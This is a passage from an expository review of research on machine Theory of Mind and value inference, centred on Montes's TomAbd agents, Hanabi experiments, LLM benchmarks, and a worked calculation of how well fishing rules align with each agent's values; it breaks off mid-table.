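This distance is 1 when all 25 identities seem equally likely and 0 when the player is certain of the right one. The percentages show how much the explanation for an action reduces the distance that remains after the player has considered the action alone. For example, a player that gives the true identity a probability of 20% is at distance 0.5. Removing 85% of that distance raises the probability to about 79%.

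Montes also estimates that inferences provide 15% to 19% of the information players gain but account for 28% to 38% of the final score. The calculation assumes that information from other sources is worth as many points per unit in teams with Theory of Mind as in teams without it. This assumption may be wrong, since a player who understands why a teammate gave a hint could make better use of the hint's literal content.

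The two-player scores vary much more with Theory of Mind (standard deviation 5.9) than without it (2.9). A minority of games ending at zero after three wrong plays would produce this spread. By Montes's account, the scores are in line with those of other agents that follow written rules, but well below the 24.6 averaged by the best Hanabi program of the time, which combined such rules with learning. Montes was not trying to beat that program, and the relevant comparison is between the same agents with and without Theory of Mind.

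In that comparison, though, the agents without Theory of Mind had no other way to interpret a hint. Given the rule "play a card if a hint singles it out", Cathy would have made the same move without any model of Alice. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, distinguish the behavioural level, on which the two versions of Cathy look identical, from the mechanistic level, on which only one of them reasons about Alice's mind. They cite a program that learned statistical patterns from human play in the negotiation game Coloured Trails and did about as well as one with explicit Theory of Mind. They also argue that people mostly rely on scripts and habits, and start to reason about each other's minds when something unexpected happens.

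An agent can use shortcuts of this kind only if it has experience or a convention. Alice has neither when somebody proposes an untried rule, so she has a stronger reason than Cathy to model Bob explicitly.

### Other ways to model an agent

Most earlier BDI designs keep a separate, permanent model of each other agent, and Montes describes several of them. Harbers and colleagues (2009) built two for virtual training systems, both storing other agents' beliefs, rules and goals. One has explicit rules for how the others combine these into plans, following theory-theory. The other runs the stored beliefs and goals through the agent's own reasoner, following simulation theory. This second design was lighter and easier to reuse. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018 and 2019) used Jason, as Montes does, but to study deception. Their agents track how a message, true or false, would change the listener's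 beliefs, and from that infer the listener's goals and likely actions. A later version adds trust and different types of agent.

Sindlar and colleagues (2011) came closer to TomAbd with what they call mental state abduction. Their system infers the beliefs and goals behind a sequence of observed actions, which could make characters in role-playing games more believable. TomAbd, by contrast, explains one action at a time and infers only beliefs. Montes notes that Sindlar's system is limited to first-order reasoning and that its designers do not explain how the agent uses the explanations.

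Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2022) object in *Abstracting Minds* to models built from single beliefs because an agent that works with people would accumulate too many. Their agent condenses beliefs into broader concepts, such as trust, respect, roles, norms and values. For example, a software doctor and a human doctor disagree about a diagnosis. The software has information that the human doctor went to a top medical school, has a perfect diagnostic record and recently won an award. It condenses these facts into the belief that she is excellent. Another rule turns that belief into respect, which can lead the software to defer to her. The software can also apply the same procedure to what she knows about the software, and conclude that she respects it.

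An abstraction needs little updating. For example, after a thousand observations, a trust score based on kept and broken commitments will hardly change with each new one. But an abstraction discards detail that may matter, since an excellent doctor can still be wrong about a particular patient. It can also rest on a doubtful inference. Erdogan and colleagues concede that a poor interview between a doctor and a patient need not mean that they dislike each other. Believing that Bob is trustworthy would help Alice decide whether to rely on his announcements, but it would not give her a number for how well a rule serves achievement.

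| Design | What the agent keeps about others | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | A stored model of each agent | Explaining behaviour in staff training |
| Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues | A stored model of each agent | Choosing what to say, including lies |
| Sindlar and colleagues | Beliefs and goals inferred from a sequence of actions | Believable game characters |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Trust, respect, norms and values abstracted from beliefs | Choosing how to work with a person |
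| TomAbd | Clauses from which it builds an estimate when needed | Learning from what others do |

If an agent stores a separate model for each viewpoint, the number of models grows quickly when agents reason about each other's reasoning. With $n$ agents, each agent has $(n-1)^k$ possible viewpoints of length $k$. In a group of five, that is 4 for first-order reasoning, 16 more for second-order and 64 more for third-order, so each agent would have to keep 84 belief bases up to date. TomAbd needs only the belief base in use and one backup, apart from the explanations it stores.

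It instead spends time rebuilding the estimate whenever it needs one. A single run of the abduction task took hundreds of milliseconds in Hanabi, and longer in larger teams. An estimate built on demand is also limited to what follows from Alice's current beliefs. If she deletes her record of the report Bob heard, her estimate loses his belief about the north bank, even though he still holds it. A stored model of Bob could have preserved that belief.

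Nobody has established how deep the nesting should go. De Weerd and colleagues, whose work Montes cites, found that first- and second-order reasoning gives a clear advantage in competitive games, but that the benefit of going deeper does not justify the added complexity. Montes, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming*, leave the question open for TomAbd and expect each further level to increase uncertainty and computing time. Errors also carry over to deeper levels, so if Alice is wrong about what Bob has heard, she will probably be wrong about what he thinks she has heard from him.

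### When the rules about others are wrong

Everything Alice infers about Bob depends on clauses that somebody wrote about him. In *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*, Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) present an earlier version of the model and explicitly assume that all agents describe the world in the same terms, that all know and follow one agreed strategy, and that nobody misperceives the world or anyone's actions. They acknowledge that an agent departing from the strategy would mislead its teammates.

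In the red hint example, suppose Alice follows a convention under which a hint can also mean "keep this card for later", and the card is a red 5. Cathy, who knows only the convention about playable cards, still infers a red 4. Her reasoning is valid and passes every consistency check, but when she plays the card, the team loses a life. If her rules had included both reasons for giving a hint, she would have found both explanations and could have waited.

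Agents in a Hanabi team share a goal and can agree on conventions beforehand, whereas Alice and Bob have different owners and may never have agreed on anything. Bob might sail north because his owner likes the view, or because he wants Alice to think that the stock there is high. TomAbd can list several explanations for an action, but only from the causes its rules mention, so Alice cannot infer these motives if her action rules for Bob do not cover them.

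The 2022 version also uses knowledge instead of belief, and an agent can attribute a fact to another agent only if it takes the fact to be true itself. Alice needs to attribute to Bob the mistaken belief about the north bank and an idea of achievement that she does not share, and the 2022 version allows neither. The later definition with `believes` clauses drops this restriction.

Simulation also relies on assumptions that are not written in any clause. After Alice loads Bob's estimated beliefs, she draws conclusions from them with her own reasoner, which applies every rule without error and treats each fact as either true or false. But Bob may not be a BDI agent. If he runs on a language model or acts on a hunch, Alice could estimate all his beliefs correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

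### Definitions of machine Theory of Mind

Whether TomAbd counts as Theory of Mind depends on the definition. Van der Meulen and colleagues define Theory of Mind as making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable mental states. TomAbd fits this definition closely, since it explains actions by beliefs. They also warn against building Theory of Mind as a single module, because in humans it seems to arise from many processes that differ between tasks. TomAbd, however, is a separate function that the agent's code calls at points the programmer has chosen. This avoids constant, demanding reasoning about other agents' minds, but van der Meulen and colleagues consider knowing when and how to use such reasoning part of Theory of Mind, and in TomAbd the programmer decides that.

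Cuzzolin asks for more. He defines machine Theory of Mind as the problem of learning a process $f$ that produces a model $m$ of an agent, or of a class of agents:

$$f : \text{agents} \to \text{models}, \qquad m : \text{environments} \to \text{insights}$$

An insight can be the agent's intention, its next decision or its emotional state. For Bob, $f$ would produce a model that turns a description of the harbour into conclusions about what he thinks and will do. $f$ has to keep revising the model as Alice gains experience. Cuzzolin derives eight principles from research on psychology, neuroscience and AI, and TomAbd meets some of them.

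| Cuzzolin's principle | TomAbd |
|---|---|
| Keep updating models from experience | Updates what others believe, but not the rules about how they think |
| Without evidence, start from one's own thinking | Uses its own reasoner, but attributes only beliefs that a clause supplies |
| Learn from both observing and interacting | Interprets actions it observes, but does not learn from the success of its own |
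| Combine simulation with testing hypotheses | Simulates others, and checks its explanations for consistency |
| Seek evidence to resolve ambiguity | Does not do this unless a programmer adds it |
| Handle higher orders | Works at any depth, though the Hanabi tests used only the first |
| Produce several kinds of insight | Produces beliefs only |
| Represent uncertainty | Lists possible explanations without probabilities, unless a programmer adds them |

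By this definition, Alice's clauses about Bob amount to a hand-written $m$, and TomAbd has no $f$. This is common, since Cuzzolin finds that few systems outside reinforcement learning keep learning about others over time. The principles also require more than an agent like Alice always needs. If Bob's owner published Bob's instructions, she could rely on accurate clauses without learning anything, but she needs $f$ when nobody can tell her what to write.

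One way to avoid writing the clauses is to use a language model. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) has language models play the same game and prompts them for Theory of Mind reasoning. The player who receives a hint must explain why the other player gave it (first-order reasoning), and the player who gives the hint must describe how the receiver will understand it (second-order reasoning). This needs no list of abducibles and no action rules for each teammate. But the models answer in text, and Alice would need that text translated into facts and rules before she could load it into her belief base and compute with it.

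## Finding out what another agent values

When Alice takes Bob's viewpoint, she scores outcomes with the semantics function she attributes to him. TomAbd does not specify where she gets that function. Bob's owner could publish it, but might instead keep it private or misstate it to get a better deal. Alice would then have to infer it from what Bob and his owner do, say and feel.

Suppose Bob opposes a rule that the boats split the day's catch equally. He may mean something unusual by achievement, such as catching more than Alice, which an equal split makes impossible. He may agree with Alice about what achievement and equality mean but give equality little weight. Or he may believe that splitting the catch would make both crews lazy, in which case he could share all of Alice's values. Evidence about how crews behave would answer his objection only in the last case. Alice therefore has to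 separate what Bob means by a value, how much weight he gives it, and what he believes about the facts.

### Emotional reactions

People often reveal what they care about by how they react to events. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, propose a logic that lets an agent use such reactions. They treat a value as a fact that somebody wants to be true, and define joy as

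$$\mathrm{joy}_i(a, v) = B_i(v \wedge \langle -a \rangle \neg v) \wedge \mathrm{Val}_i(v)$$

Agent $i$ is joyful about action $a$ with respect to $v$ if $v$ is one of its values and it believes that $v$ is true now and was false before the action. An observer who knows which fact the joy is about therefore learns one of the agent's beliefs and one of its values.

Usually the observer sees only the emotion and the action that caused it. Luo and colleagues call this an incomplete emotion. In their example, a robot sees its user become distressed after dropping a cup of coffee. The user might care about the cup or about the coffee, so the robot builds an argument for each. The framework allows only one value behind each emotion, so the two arguments attack each other and the robot can accept neither. Later, the user drops an empty cup and shows no distress. This gives the robot a blocking argument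 that defeats the argument for the cup, so it can now accept the argument for the coffee.

Alice could do the same with Bob's owner. If he is annoyed when her boat earns 10 and his earns 5, he may mind his low income or the gap between their incomes. If he shows no annoyance when his boat earns 10 and hers earns 5, she has a blocking argument against the gap as the explanation.

In this scheme, blocking arguments attack supporting arguments and not the other way round, so one day on which the owner hides his annoyance could outweigh many days on which he shows it. The output is an unweighted list of values that somebody has or lacks, and Luo and colleagues leave preferences between values to future work. The method also works only on agents that show emotion. Alice can watch Bob's owner, but Bob is a program and shows no emotion unless a programmer has given him one.

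### Learning from comparisons and choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that does produce weights. It first learns a grounding function, which scores outcomes by each value, as a set of semantics functions would. It then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

The input to the first stage is a set of comparisons. Experts look at two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and state how much better one of them serves a single value. If $A(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$, the comparison with $\tau'$ is the number

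$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 0.73. A neural network learns a reward for each step so that the total rewards of the trajectories reproduce these numbers. The comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so the learned scores may all be too high or too low by the same amount. This doesn't change which trajectory is better or by how much.

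The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an agent's behaviour to infer what rewards it is pursuing. The program starts with arbitrary weights and computes how an agent with those weights would act. It compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each state, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning building weighs professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk). In Roadworld, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The learned grounding functions ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones in Firefighters but were sometimes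 much further off in Roadworld.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the program estimates that the driver gives sustainability a weight of about 0.15. The learned weights still lead to the same routes as the true ones. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel.

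The mistake would start to matter if a new norm broke that link. If the city raised the speed limit so that the fastest roads burned more fuel, the learned weights would score those roads too low for the first driver. Alice runs this risk whenever she judges a proposed rule, because the rule may separate things that have always gone together.

The tests were also easier than her task, because the simulated agents fitted the method's assumptions exactly and the second stage used their complete decision rules instead of a limited sample of their choices. The method computes behaviour from how the environment really works, so it cannot represent an agent with false beliefs. It also assumes that everybody means roughly the same thing by each value.

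Alice could relax this last assumption by running the first stage on Bob's owner alone. She might ask him whether there is more achievement in an outcome where she earns 12 and Bob earns 11 or in one where she earns 5 and Bob earns 9. By achievement, he probably means a high income if he picks the first, and earning more than she does if he picks the second.

Economists also infer preferences from choices, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can be more useful than copying behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data show little about how people would act under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make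 most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Like Alice's predictions about Bob, these predictions depend on preferences staying the same when the rule changes.

### Inferring one value from another

Bob will not have reacted to most of the rules somebody might propose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger near one. He infers this from other things the stranger probably wants, such as staying healthy.

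In his model, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)] - [V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)]$$

The probabilities are the estimates of the person whose values are in question. Suppose Bob values a good catch at 1 and a poor one at -1, and is neutral about the first-come rule itself. He thinks his boat is fast, so he expects the rule to raise his chance of a good catch from 0.5 to 0.7. The impact is (0.7 - 0.3) - (0.5 - 0.5) = 0.4, so he should favour the rule. If he had the same values but thought that Alice's boat was faster and that his chance would fall to 0.4, the impact would be -0.2 and he should oppose the rule.

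The probabilities should describe only what the rule would cause. If harbours tend to adopt such rules when fish are scarce, news of the rule might lower Bob's expectations by suggesting that fish are scarce, but that is no reason for him to oppose it. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends calculating the effect of an intervention that brings about the outcome, while leaving beliefs about the outcome's causes unchanged.

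An observer can also reason backwards from behaviour to values. If a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination, the observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. A Bayesian program would give each combination of beliefs and values a starting probability, then raise the probability of those that make her behaviour likely. De Font-Reaulx objects to summarising her values in an ordinary utility function, because it would show that she ranks vaccination highly but not why. A program that relied on such a function might expect her to want the vaccine even after she learned that it did not work.

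He argues for a way to build such a program but reports no tests of one. The program would still need to get Bob's intrinsic values from somewhere. If Bob values the old custom of taking turns for its own sake, $r$ is negative for a rule that abolishes it, and Alice can't derive that from his interest in a good catch.

### One choice, two explanations

De Font-Reaulx points out that a shopper who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. The difficulty of telling such explanations apart is called the identifiability problem.

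Alice has the same difficulty when Bob sails to the north bank and leaves the south bank to her. The table lists what he would do under four combinations of beliefs and values.

| | Bob believes the north bank is richer | Bob believes the south bank is richer |
|---|---|---|
| He wants the larger catch for himself | Sails north | Sails south |
| He wants Alice to have the larger catch | Sails south | Sails north |

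Bob's trip north rules out two of the four combinations of value and belief. He is either ambitious and thinks the north is richer, or generous and thinks it is poorer. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the chance that he is ambitious is still one half. Watching him sail north again would not help, because he would make the same trip in either case.

If Alice already knows something about his beliefs, the same trip becomes informative. Suppose she is 90% sure that he thinks the north is richer, because she knows which reports he has heard. If she started with even odds on his values, the chance that he is ambitious rises to

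$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) applies this kind of reasoning to beliefs, preferences and biases together. Its program infers them from an agent's moves around a simple grid, allowing for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation, like a smoker who wishes to quit. The program reached the same kinds of conclusions as human judges who saw the same behaviour. Several explanations often fitted the same few actions, which the human judges also noticed.

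*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that an agent's goals can remain ambiguous even with infinite data, because different goals can produce identical behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer an agent's goals from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent plans. For example, Bob might also have gone north if he wanted a small catch but was very bad at getting one. Alice rules this out only by assuming that he is reasonably competent.

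With that assumption, she can look for evidence on which the two remaining explanations disagree.

| What Alice does | Ambitious Bob | Generous Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out which reports he has received | They favour the north bank | They favour the south bank |
| Convinces him that the south bank is richer | He switches to the south | He keeps sailing north |
| Lets him divide a catch that both can see | He takes the larger share | He gives her the larger share |

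The last two tests work because they control Bob's beliefs or make them irrelevant. They can still mislead her if Bob realises she is testing him, since an ambitious Bob might share a catch to seem generous before they negotiate.

Changes in behaviour over time offer another clue to what an agent values. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. Their neural network compares each pedestrian's habits with recent trips. A pedestrian who stops going to a favourite café may still like it but think it has closed. Training the network required the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, which the researchers knew only because they had built the simulation.

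The network got better at estimating preferences during training but remained poor at detecting false beliefs, with an F1 score of 33.3%. Labelling every place as open would score 0%. Removing the part that estimated beliefs changed the network's accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Alice therefore can't conclude that she understands Bob's beliefs just because she is good at predicting where he will go.

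### Can a language model supply the estimates?

A language model can read what Bob's owner has said and suggest what he believes and values. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, recall an early result that seemed promising, in which GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Other researchers found that models failed after small changes to such stories that would probably not confuse a person. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difference between matching people's behaviour and matching their reasoning, a distinction that van der Meulen and colleagues also make. Alice mainly needs the answers to stay correct in situations that are new to the model.

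A language model can identify what someone believes but fail to predict what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three fairly small open models. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B identified people's mental states correctly in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, when guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. A reminder about the person's mental state raised the figure to 63.2%, and brief extra training on related questions raised it further to 69.7%. This suggests using the model to identify Bob's beliefs and Alice's own reasoner to work out what he would do.

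Stronger language models can use their estimates of an opponent to choose their own moves. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk. A computer-controlled employer tried to anticipate the employee's choice and decided whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. GPT-4.1 did so only when the prompt made it predict the employer's move first. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication better than people did.

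These results are weaker evidence about values, because the rules of both games fixed what each player was trying to achieve. Higher earnings also did not always come from better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more when it had to predict the employer's move, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

Other tests deal with values directly. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models which of Schwartz's ten values each of 1,000 short Russian texts expressed. Across the models, the first answer was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right on its first answer. People find the task hard too, as two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. The results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers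 took the correct answers from two other language models and kept only texts on which those two agreed.

About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, and some were much more common in one direction than the other. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. If Bob's owner demanded equal access to the fishing grounds for everyone, a model might label this as care for the crews he knows. Alice could then wrongly expect him to accept a rule that favours his friends.

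Identifying the value behind a series of choices seems harder. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues showed nine models the choices of a user who always preferred one combination of a value and a superficial feature, such as universalism in formal language over justice in informal language. They then swapped the features and asked whether the user would choose universalism in informal language or justice in formal language. The models picked the option with the user's preferred value in only 30% of cases, and stayed below 50% even when explicitly told to follow the value.

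This is the identifiability problem again, because the user's earlier choices fit a preference for formality just as well as a commitment to universalism. The models' answers were not logically wrong. They show which explanation a model defaults to when the evidence fits both, and Alice would probably want it to default to the other one. She could distinguish the two by giving the model examples in which universalism and formality vary separately.

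If Bob runs on a language model, even asking him directly may not settle what he values. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) compared models' ratings of responses, their choices between conflicting values and their free answers across 5,144 situations. A model's ratings matched its choices fairly well but were a weaker guide to its free answers. The order of the options also affected the choices of every model configuration with usable data. Alice's estimate of Bob's values could therefore depend on whether she asked him to rate rules, choose between them or discuss them.

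*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with the habits that distort its choices. Its Bayesian method uses decisions in a repeated game to calculate the probability of each combination of preferences and habits, so uncertainty about the habits carries over into the estimate of the preferences. The calculation assumes that the researcher knows how the game works and how the model expects its partner to behave. Alice could use such a result to keep several possible versions of Bob's values and judge a rule by each. If the rule fit all the plausible versions, she would not need to find out which one was his.

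## Computing alignment from another agent's viewpoint

Alice can predict where a rule leads, score the result by a value, and reason from her estimate of Bob's beliefs. Montes combines the three in one function, which returns the alignment of a set of norms $N$ with a value $v$ from any viewpoint $P$:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{P}_{N,v} = \sum_{z} p(z)\, f^{P}_{v}(z)$$

Each outcome $z$ still contributes its score times its probability $p(z)$. The score $f^{P}_{v}(z)$ is now taken from viewpoint $P$, but the probability is the same from every viewpoint. $\mathrm{Algn}^{A}$ is Alice's own judgement, $\mathrm{Algn}^{A,B}$ is her estimate of Bob's, and $\mathrm{Algn}^{A,B,A}$ is her estimate of what Bob thinks her judgement is.

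### The algorithm

The norms, the value and the viewpoint can change with every call. The other inputs normally stay the same: a description of the interaction in ASL, a way to turn outcomes into utilities, an assumption about how players choose, and Alice's clauses about what others believe. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Add the proposed norms to the rules already in force.
2. Build the game tree and record the facts that hold at each end point.
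3. Use those facts to assign each player a utility at each end point.
4. Solve the game, which gives every branch a probability.
5. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each end point.
6. Load the clauses about what others believe, and set the total to 0.
7. Add the facts of one end point to the belief base.
8. Back up the belief base.
9. Replace it with the estimate of what the agent at the end of the viewpoint believes.
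10. Score the end point with the semantics function, multiply the score by the end point's probability, and add the result to the total.
11. Restore the backup and delete the end point's facts.
12. Repeat steps 7 to 11 for every other end point, then return the total.

Alice adds the facts before she swaps belief bases, so her clauses about Bob can refer to them. This lets her estimate what Bob would believe if the day had ended that way, including his mistaken beliefs. For her own judgement, she leaves the viewpoint empty, and step 9 changes nothing.

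Suppose Alice wants to know how well the first-in-time rule serves equality in Bob's eyes. Both boats race to spot 1, which is worth 10, and the loser sails on to spot 2, which is worth 5, at a cost of 2. Bob wins with probability 0.62, so steps 1 to 5 give two possible outcomes:

- **Bob wins.** He earns 10 and Alice earns 3. Alice thinks he overlooks her travel costs, so in her estimate of his beliefs she has earned 5. She also thinks that he measures equality by the rescaled ratio of the lower income to the higher one. The score is 2 × 5/10 - 1 = 0.
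- **Alice wins.** She earns 10 and Bob earns 3. He knows what his own journey cost, so the score is 2 × 3/10 - 1 = -0.4.

The alignment is 0.62 × 0 + 0.38 × (-0.4) = -0.15, which is the figure Montes reports.

### The Jason implementation

Montes implemented the function as a Jason agent class called `AlgnAgent`, which extends the TomAbd agent. A plan can call it like any other action. For example, Alice might use this plan when somebody proposes a rule set:

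```
+proposal(Level) <-
    integration.alignment(achievement, "fishers", fishers, Level,
        "payoffs", "earnings", [bob], Degree);
    .print(Degree).
```

The first argument names a value or a combination of values. The next two give the location of the ASL description and the name of the interaction. `Level` sets the highest rule priority to include. For the fishery, 0 selects the default rules, 1 adds the race rule, and 2 also adds the announcement rule. The next two strings identify a Python file and the function in it that assigns utilities. The list specifies the viewpoint, and the action stores its result in `Degree`.

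Alice passes only the name of the value, so after the swap she uses whichever semantics function she attributes to Bob.

Selecting rules by priority means that each level includes all the levels below it, so Alice cannot evaluate the announcement rule without the race rule unless she has a separate description for it. The algorithm also rebuilds and re-solves the game on every call. Comparing three rule sets by five values from two viewpoints takes 30 calls, although there are only three different games.

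### Different facts and different meanings

Bob's score for an outcome can differ from Alice's because he believes different facts about it or because he means something else by the value. Alice needs a separate clause for each. This one describes his mistake about her travel costs:

```
believes(bob, utility(alice, V), fishers) :-
    at(alice, There) & at(bob, Here) & There \== Here &
    productivity(There, V).
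```

It states that if the boats end up at different spots, Bob thinks Alice has earned the full value of her spot. The last argument of `believes` names the interaction, so Alice can attribute one idea of equality to Bob at the fishery and another at the market.

To attribute a different meaning of equality to Bob, she puts a whole `value(equality, ...)` rule inside a `believes` clause. If she thinks he means the same thing she does, a general clause can copy her own rule into her estimate of his beliefs. The scores may still differ, because the rule will use his facts.

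The table separates the two effects for the outcome in which Bob wins the race.

| | Alice's facts (10 and 3) | Bob's supposed facts (10 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's meaning, $1 - 2G$ | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Bob's supposed meaning, the rescaled ratio | -0.40 | 0 |

Bob's meaning of equality gives a lower score than Alice's, but his mistake about her earnings raises the score under either meaning. If Alice thought he knew her true earnings, she would estimate his judgement of the race rule at -0.40 instead of -0.15.

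The distinction also affects how Alice should respond to a disagreement. Telling Bob what the journey cost her could correct his mistake, but it would not change what he means by equality.

### The fishers example

Montes illustrates the function using the three rule sets from the fishers game, with Alice as the announcer. Alice has her own meaning for each of five values and an estimate of the meaning Bob gives it. The best spot is worth 10, and $U_A$ and $U_B$ are Alice's and Bob's earnings.

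| Value | What Alice means by it | What she thinks Bob means by it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index | $2 \cdot \min/\max - 1$, or -1 if either income is zero or less |
| Achievement | $U_A / 10$ | $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(U_B - U_A)$ |
| Power | +1 if she wins a fight or race, -1 if she loses one, otherwise 0 | The same, applied to him |
| Benevolence | +1 if there is no fight or race, otherwise -1 | The same |
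| Conformity | +1 if she goes to the spot she announced, -1 if she goes elsewhere, 0 if she was not the announcer | The same, applied to him |

By achievement, Alice means earning a lot, while she thinks that Bob means earning more than she does. The arctangent turns any difference in earnings into a score between -1 and +1. These are the published results:

| Value | Default: Alice | Default: Bob | First-in-time: Alice | First-in-time: Bob | First-to-announce: Alice | First-to-announce: Bob |
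|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | -0.51 | 0.76 | -0.15 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.00 | -0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 | -0.13 | -0.24 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | -0.02 | -0.02 | -1.00 | -1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 | -0.57 | 0.09 | -0.73 | 3.84 | 0.13 |

The columns headed "Bob" are Alice's estimates. The announcement rule has the highest sum from both viewpoints, so Montes concludes that Alice would propose it and believe Bob also considers it the best of the three.

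An average score can hide bad outcomes. Under the default rules, the boats are predicted to fight about half the time, yet the rules average -0.02 on benevolence, which looks neutral. Montes mentions that where some outcomes are especially harmful, a designer could give extra weight to outcomes that score near -1.

### Checking the equality scores

The two agents' scores for equality look very different, but the two formulas are closely related. For incomes that are not negative, let $r$ be the lower income divided by the higher one. Alice's formula then simplifies to

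$$1 - 2G = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and Bob's is $2r - 1$. Alice's runs from 0 to 1 and Bob's from -1 to 1, so the same outcome can look fairly equal to her and neutral to him. Both increase with $r$, so they agree on which outcomes are more equal, and both sets of published scores put the announcement rule first and the default rules last.

For the announcement rule, the table gives one of Alice's scores as 0.84, but her formula, $1 - 2G$, gives 0.67 when she earns 10 and Bob earns 5. Her achievement score of 1.00 confirms her earnings, and Bob's score of -0.87 corresponds to a gap of 5 between their incomes.

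Adding 8 to both incomes before calculating the Gini index gives 0.84 and also reproduces the other two entries, 0.76 and 0.50. The most a fisher can lose in this game is 8, by paying 2 for a journey and then losing a fight, so Montes's program probably adds 8 to all incomes to avoid negative ones. The index does not work with negative incomes. For example, if Alice wins a fight and the two fishers end with 10 and -6, the formula as stated gives -3, which is outside the permitted range.

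Without the shift, the formula measures equality by the ratio between incomes, so 10 and 6 count as more equal than 2 and 1. The shift makes it measure the gap instead, which reverses that order. Alice prefers the announcement rule overall with or without the shift, since her unshifted sums are 3.67 for that rule and -0.21 for the race rule. The university's repository lists an errata sheet with Montes's thesis that may correct or explain these entries.

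### Is the announcement rule the best choice?

Montes gives two reasons why the announcement rule is best for Alice. It has the highest alignment with every value except power, and it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other rule set does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. But the default rules are also Pareto optimal for Alice, because they score higher than the announcement rule on power. Only the race rule is not Pareto optimal, because the announcement rule scores higher on all five values. Alice therefore cannot choose by Pareto optimality alone and has to weigh the values against each other. Her preference for the announcement rule is stable, because the default rules would come out ahead only if she gave power more than about 22 times the weight of each other value.

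The conclusion about Bob is much less secure. All three rule sets are Pareto optimal from his supposed viewpoint, as Montes points out, so it depends entirely on the unweighted sum. If achievement has weight $w$ and the other values have weight 1, his totals are:

- $1.00 - 0.87w$ for the announcement rule
- $-0.66 + 0.09w$ for the default rules
- $-0.92 + 0.19w$ for the race rule

| Weight of achievement | Rules that Bob seems to prefer |
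|---|---|
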